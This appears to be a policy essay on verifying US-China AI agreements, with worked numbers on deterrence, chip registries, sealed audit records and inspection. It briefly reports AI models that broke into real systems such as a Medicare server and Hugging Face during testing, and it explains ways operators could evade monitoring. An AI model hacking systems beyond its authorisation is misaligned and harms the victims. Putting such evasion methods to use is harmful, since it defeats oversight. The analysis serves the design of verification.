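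In Australia, OpenAI's email described how a model had got the Medicare server to carry out instructions through a public page without a password. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not noticed the breach, but its staff could now look for the weakness, and they confirmed on 15 September that it existed. This supported OpenAI's account of the break-in but didn't test its statement that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records. Investigators would have to compare that statement with the server's logs.

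OpenAI reported the breach by email to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the delay and the choice of inbox. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the weeks between finding the breach and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). Much of this timeline became public only because a senator requested the correspondence and a minister tabled it in parliament in November. A foreign government probably could not rely on Beijing to release similar documents.

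Google had known about its model's three breaches since late July, but it confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google had contacted the affected companies. A spokesperson said Google had also notified authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google argued that the public didn't need to know because the model had done no harm, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). A government could give the same reason for not alerting a rival, since the US-China texts do not define an incident.

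Investigating one incident can uncover others. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. PBS reported that OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs, and it found three break-ins. Neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion in July, some of these cases might still be unknown.

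The table therefore can't show how likely an incident is to come to light, because it contains only those that did.

### How late exposure can come and still deter

The earlier condition for lying assumed that a government caught in a lie loses what it hoped to gain. When exposure comes late, the government may already have used its advantage, for instance by training in secret while its rival paused. It then keeps the gain, and honesty pays only if

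p × dᵀ × L > G.

L and G are still the loss and the gain, p is the chance that the lie comes out, and T is the delay in years. Earlier, d stood for the chance of exposure. Here it is the yearly discount, meaning the weight a government gives to a loss one year away compared with the same loss today.

If p = 0.7, d = 0.8, L = 10 and G = 5, and exposure would come after one year, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6. This exceeds the gain of 5, so the government is better off telling the truth. If exposure would come after two years, the expected loss is about 4.5, and the government is better off lying. The expected loss equals the gain when exposure would come after about 18 months.

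A higher chance of exposure can make up for some delay. To be deterred, the government would have to expect a more than 62.5% chance of exposure if it came after one year, 78% if after two and 98% if after three. After four years, even certain exposure would not deter it.

In practice a government doesn't know when a lie will come out. Suppose that at the end of each year there is the same chance h that it does, provided it hasn't already. Adding up the discounted losses over all future years gives

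L × h × d ÷ (1 − d × (1 − h)).

With the same L and d, this equals the gain of 5 when h is 25%. The government therefore no longer benefits from a lie that has a one-in-four chance of being discovered each year, even though it would expect the lie to stay hidden in any particular year.

The delays in the 2026 incidents were short by comparison. The public learned of the Medicare breach 97 days after it happened, and in the first example a delay of that length would reduce the expected loss only from 7 to about 6.6. The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed secret for twenty years after 1972, and a delay that long would reduce the expected loss to below 0.1.

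A government with a low d is harder to deter. If its leaders expect to leave office soon, or think that a lead in AI will protect them from punishment, they might count next year's loss at half its value. The expected loss after one year would then be 3.5, which is less than they would gain by lying.

### Claims that later evidence may not settle

Some models are never released. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI described as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that also took part. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype, and it deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the attack. If the American government had told China how good the prototype was at hacking, China could not have checked the claim by waiting for the model to be released.

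A release shows only that the model has an ability by that date. Suppose a government states on 1 June that no laboratory in the country has a model that can break into a well-defended network, and one of its companies releases such a model on 1 October. The model may have had the ability in May, when only the company's staff could use it, or may have gained it from more training in September. Test results from May could show which happened if the company had run the right test and outsiders could be sure that nobody had since altered the results, for example because the company had sealed its records in advance.

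Without such records, the receiver would have to interview employees. Baker and colleagues suggest that inconsistencies between their accounts might expose a false claim, but consider it unclear how well this would work against skilled liars. Employees may also sincerely disagree about when a model first had an ability that it showed in one attempt out of fifty.

Published weights can also make an honest government look dishonest. Researchers may later find a way to get a model to do something that nobody could get it to do when the government reported in June that it was weak. Because the weights haven't changed, the June report could look like a lie by December.

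## Agreed measures that make AI development easier to observe

Two governments that don't want to wait years for evidence can agree on cooperative measures, which are steps one side takes so that the other can observe an event it would otherwise miss. START I, the nuclear arms treaty that Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, contained several. Satellites and other national technical means still supplied most of the evidence about compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, and the cooperative measures increased what they could detect.

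### Open roofs and readable signals

Satellites could photograph the garages for truck-mounted missiles but could not count the trucks inside. Article XII of the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty* let either side name a group of these garages. The other side then had 12 hours to open the roofs and move the trucks alongside or halfway out, and had to leave them there until 18 hours after the request. This gave satellites at least six hours to count the trucks, and the requesting side could time its request so that a satellite would pass over in daylight. Similar rules covered missile trains and the bombers at a chosen air base.

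Each side could make seven requests a year, and a request for trucks could cover at most a tenth of the other side's total. The host didn't know which garages its rival would choose. If a fifth of them held more trucks than declared, seven random requests would include at least one of these with a probability of

1 − 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.79.

The host might have driven its surplus trucks into a forest within 12 hours, but a satellite could have seen them on the road. No inspector entered the base, so the rival learned how many trucks there were without seeing one up close.

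Article X covered telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to its engineers during a test flight. The other side could often receive these signals but could not read them when they were encrypted. The treaty required both sides to broadcast all such measurements and banned encryption, jamming and narrow radio beams. After each test, the testing side also handed over tapes of the signals and data to help interpret them.

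One use of telemetry was to count warheads. A missile's acceleration is its thrust divided by its mass, so if the last stage weighs 2,000 kilograms before it releases a warhead and 1,800 kilograms afterwards, the same thrust produces 11% more acceleration. Each jump in acceleration shows a release, and the size of the jump indicates the warhead's weight.

Each side still chose what to measure, and could encrypt or withhold some measurements on up to eleven flights a year. New START allowed fewer exchanges. According to *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (2021), published by a Russian research centre, verifying that treaty did not require telemetry, but the US Senate wanted to keep the exchanges as a confidence-building measure. The small number of exchanges kept the United States from using the data to improve its missile defences.

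### AI measures from least to most intrusive

The table lists possible measures for AI, starting with those that reveal least.

| Measure | Claim it tests | Readiness in late 2026 | Secret it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared site lists and power readings | Where declared sites are and how much power they use | Possible now; trustworthy readings need sealed meters | Pace of expansion, outages, spare capacity |
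| Visible shutdown of a hall | The hall is idle, for instance during a pause | Possible now, apparently untried | How easily the operator can do without the hall |
| Chip registry and location checks | Which chips a country has and roughly where | Registry possible now; location checks need chips that resist tampering | Size and spread of the national stock |
| Visits | How many chips of which type a site holds | Possible now | Layout, network design, sensitive customers |
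| Power and network measurement outside the chips | What kind of work the chips are doing | Needs more research and tests against cheating | Timing and size of experiments |
| Re-running samples of declared work | A training job was what the operator said it was | Needs more research and a jointly trusted data centre | Code, data and the model itself, if security fails |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Test results, internal use, pauses | Two companies have pledged to accept them | Potentially anything the company knows |

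A site list shows the receiver where to look. It also commits the sender, because if analysts later find a large site that isn't on the list, the sender has breached the agreement. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. She rates the feasibility of voluntary reporting as medium and that of compulsory hardware inventories as low, because the inventories need a central body with the power to demand them. Two governments could swap lists without such a body, but each would still need a way to make its own companies report.

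The governments can control what power readings reveal by choosing how often the meter reports. A monthly total would confirm that the hypothetical site averaged 80 MW. Hourly readings would also show every outage, and readings twice a second could show when each training run began and ended.

A visible shutdown would work like the open roofs under START. The receiver would choose a data hall, and within 12 hours the operator would switch off its chips for six hours while a thermal-imaging satellite passed over. For 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, this would cost $1.2 million. Six hours would show only that the operator could turn the hall off, because training can resume from a saved copy. A longer shutdown would be much better evidence of a pause in training. A government that announced a month's pause could agree to keep the hall switched off throughout,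 at a cost of about $144 million in unused computing. Its rival could then see that the hall was off and that keeping it off was expensive, although the training might have moved to another site.

A chip registry starts with a count, at the factory or on site, and then follows each chip. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* how a chip could also report its own rough location, by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

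greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Inner Mongolia would take more than 40 milliseconds. An operator can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem nearer without the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers. If someone extracts that key, another device in Singapore can answer in the chip's place.

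Visits need no new technology. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. They wouldn't have to open all 12,500 servers at the hypothetical site. If 5% of the servers were empty, opening 60 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one empty server. If only 1% were empty, inspectors would have to open about 300 for the same chance. They could also question staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, a precedent that Scher cites.

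Counting chips doesn't show what they do, so Baker and colleagues propose devices that would record the data passing between chips or measure their power use. Both sides would examine the devices beforehand. Engineers could fit some of them to existing sites. A United Nations brief describes meters and network monitors that detect tampering, but notes that they could not show what is happening inside the computation.

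Network equipment can also restrict what chips do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a hall into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text answers to users, but would be too slow for the far larger updates that groups must exchange to train one model together. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days to send at one megabyte per second. One group of 128 H100s working alone would need about 60 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

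However, developers are getting better at training over slow links. If they compressed the update a hundredfold, it would take 33 minutes to send, which is less than the 38 minutes between exchanges in the INTELLECT-1 run. The governments would have to set the limit with such methods in mind and lower it as the methods improved.

Re-running declared work is the most direct technical check on a training run. The operator saves copies of the model during training. The verifier picks some of the stretches between copies at random, repeats the training, and checks that each result matches the next saved copy. Suppose the operator divides the invented run into 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats ten. That is 1% of the work, so 1,000 H100s could do it in a hundred days. The verifier would have an 89% chance of catching at least one false stretch if a fifth of them were false, but only about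 a 10% chance if one in a hundred were.

The verifier needs the code, the data and the model for this, so both sides have to trust the data centre that repeats the work. Chips can also produce slightly different results from the same calculation, and the verifier has to allow for these differences without making it possible to cheat. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, how to detect code and data designed to fool this kind of check.

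### Evaluators and the White House accord

Some claims, such as a pause in training or a poor result in a hacking test, are much easier to check from inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, who work inside the company but for an outside organisation, and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised that his company would match this commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

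A permanent evaluator could read the list of training jobs before, during and after an announced pause, unlike the investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The evaluator would still depend on the company for access and might not know about a job the company kept off the list.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) describes it as voluntary and not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

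China isn't a party to the accord or the pledges, so neither gives it a right to see what an auditor or evaluator finds. It could still benefit indirectly. If auditors report problems to Washington, the American government is less likely to unknowingly pass a company's false claims on to Beijing in a notification. An evaluator could also contradict a false public statement.

Beijing's trust in an evaluator depends on whom it thinks the evaluator serves. If Beijing thinks an evaluator would confirm a real pause 95% of the time and a false one 30% of the time, a confirmation raises its belief in the pause from 50% to 76%. If it instead suspects that an American evaluator would confirm a false pause 80% of the time to protect an American company, its belief rises only to 54%. An evaluator from a third country, or one chosen by both governments, might be more convincing. Washington gains no comparable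 evidence about Chinese companies, because the pledges and the accord cover only American ones.

### Records sealed now and opened later

A developer may refuse to show its training records while they are commercially valuable but be willing to show some a year later. The receiver would then need to know that nobody had rewritten them. The receiver can check this if the developer hands over a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the records at the start. A fingerprint is a short number that a public formula calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint or to work backwards from a good fingerprint to the file.

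For the invented run, the procedure could be:

1. Every hour, software at the site writes a record of which jobs are running, on how many chips, together with a fingerprint of the latest saved model. It adds a long random number to each record.
2. At midnight, it combines the fingerprints of the day's 24 records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. The developer publishes this one.
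3. A year later, the receiver picks 30 of the run's 2,400 hours at random.
4. For each hour, the developer hands over the record, its random number and the five other fingerprints needed to recalculate the published one. The remaining records stay sealed.

Without the random number, a rival that knew the format could work out the number of chips by calculating the fingerprint for every possible number from 0 to 100,000 and seeing which one matched. The rules must also limit a developer to publishing one fingerprint a day. Otherwise it could seal several versions of its records and later open the most convenient one.

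If the fingerprints match, the opened records existed on the day of publication and nobody has changed them since. Likewise, a company that sealed its test results in May and released the model in October could then show what it had known in May.

A match doesn't show that a record was true when the software wrote it. To check that, the receiver has to compare the record with other evidence, such as power readings, or repeat part of the training. If 10% of the hourly records were false and the other evidence could expose each of them, checking 30 random hours would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

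The sealed records also cannot reveal work that nobody recorded. If the developer left out a second run, every fingerprint would still match. A sealed power meter could help at a declared site. Suppose the meter showed 240 GWh over the hundred days and the records accounted for only 180 GWh. The developer would have to explain the other 60 GWh, which would be enough for about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The meter would not detect a second run at an undeclared site.

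The main advantage of sealed records is that they don't need new chips. The United Nations brief predicts that sophisticated checks built into chips will take several years, and recommends starting with other methods such as self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails.

### When reassurance exposes secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain why arms control is so rare. As Daley summarises their argument, a state needs to see enough of its rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. An agreement is possible only if the watched side can safely give enough access to satisfy the watching side. The problem is worst when satellites aren't enough and inspectors would have to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

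In many data centres, one group of chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Daley writes that to confirm the size of a single training run, a monitor might ask about the number of chips, their connections, their workload and their network traffic. From the answers, the monitor could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the military.

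Daley adds that better technology can make the conflict worse. A rival that combines harmless-looking totals with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers may learn the timing of a laboratory's experiments. It can also store the data and analyse them years later with more capable AI. A government that fears this will release less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access. Improved monitoring therefore helps only if it reduces the access one side needs by more than it reduces the access the other side is willing to give.

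Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. American and Soviet treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers rather than warheads, partly because checking a warhead directly might reveal its design, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026). *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes a method from MIT that limits what an inspector can learn about the design by using a detector with only one pixel.

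Daley calls the equivalent property for AI filterability. A monitoring system is filterable if it separates the answer about compliance from everything else and lets the inspected side check what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. The best reply to his pessimism is research on minimal disclosure, which looks for ways to prove a claim while revealing as little else as possible. Daley reports that researchers have demonstrated a way to measure and reduce leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. So some of the conflict is avoidable, but Daley considers it still unproven that a whole monitoring system would keep its secrets from a hostile state.

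A series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, even if each one reveals little. Suppose a site has up to 100,000 chips and a rival asks whether it has more than 50,000. After ten such questions, each halving the remaining range, the rival knows the number to within about a hundred. An agreement therefore has to limit how many questions each side may ask, as START limited requests for displays.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require its international monitoring body to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. This would make each government's own checks much stronger, but each would have to assume that the other's intelligence service would read every inspection report.

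### How soon the harder measures could work

Three detailed reports estimate what governments could verify. They cover compliance with rules on AI, which usually demands more than checking a notification.

| Report | Closest to ready | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, national intelligence | Checks inside and outside the chips, which states could probably evade until research makes substantial progress |
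| Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* | Sharing knowledge of AI risks, pooling resources | Rules on computing in data centres: not verifiable today, verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Physical inspections | Most other methods, which need years of research |

The last two seem to disagree because they make different assumptions. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, but they assume strong political will and rely on inspectors to make up for missing technology. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, including that an agreement may have to cover secret military and intelligence work without exposing it. Their proposal needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have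 verified.

The reports broadly agree that research could make such checks possible, but their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be. Miles Brundage co-wrote both Baker's report and Harack's, and Scher co-wrote Harack's as well as his own. The United Nations brief drew on a roundtable of 15 experts, including several of these authors, but still found no consensus on whether checks built into hardware could work between rival states. Estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

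Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that engineers could probably take less than two years to design and test a secure, tamper-resistant processor that checks what an existing chip is doing. That time has now passed. In August 2026, Daley still described it as conjecture that monitoring could keep compliance data separate from secrets when the opponent is a state.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States has traditionally called a treaty effectively verifiable if it expects to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. A fast power meter could reveal an undeclared training run within minutes, but sealed records opened a year later would reveal a false statement only after the developer had trained and perhaps copied the model.

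Joint tests could show which measures are fast enough before governments commit to any. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks that would be too slow for AI. He proposes short rounds of tests, perhaps unofficial at first, in which agencies, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists measure what each system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.
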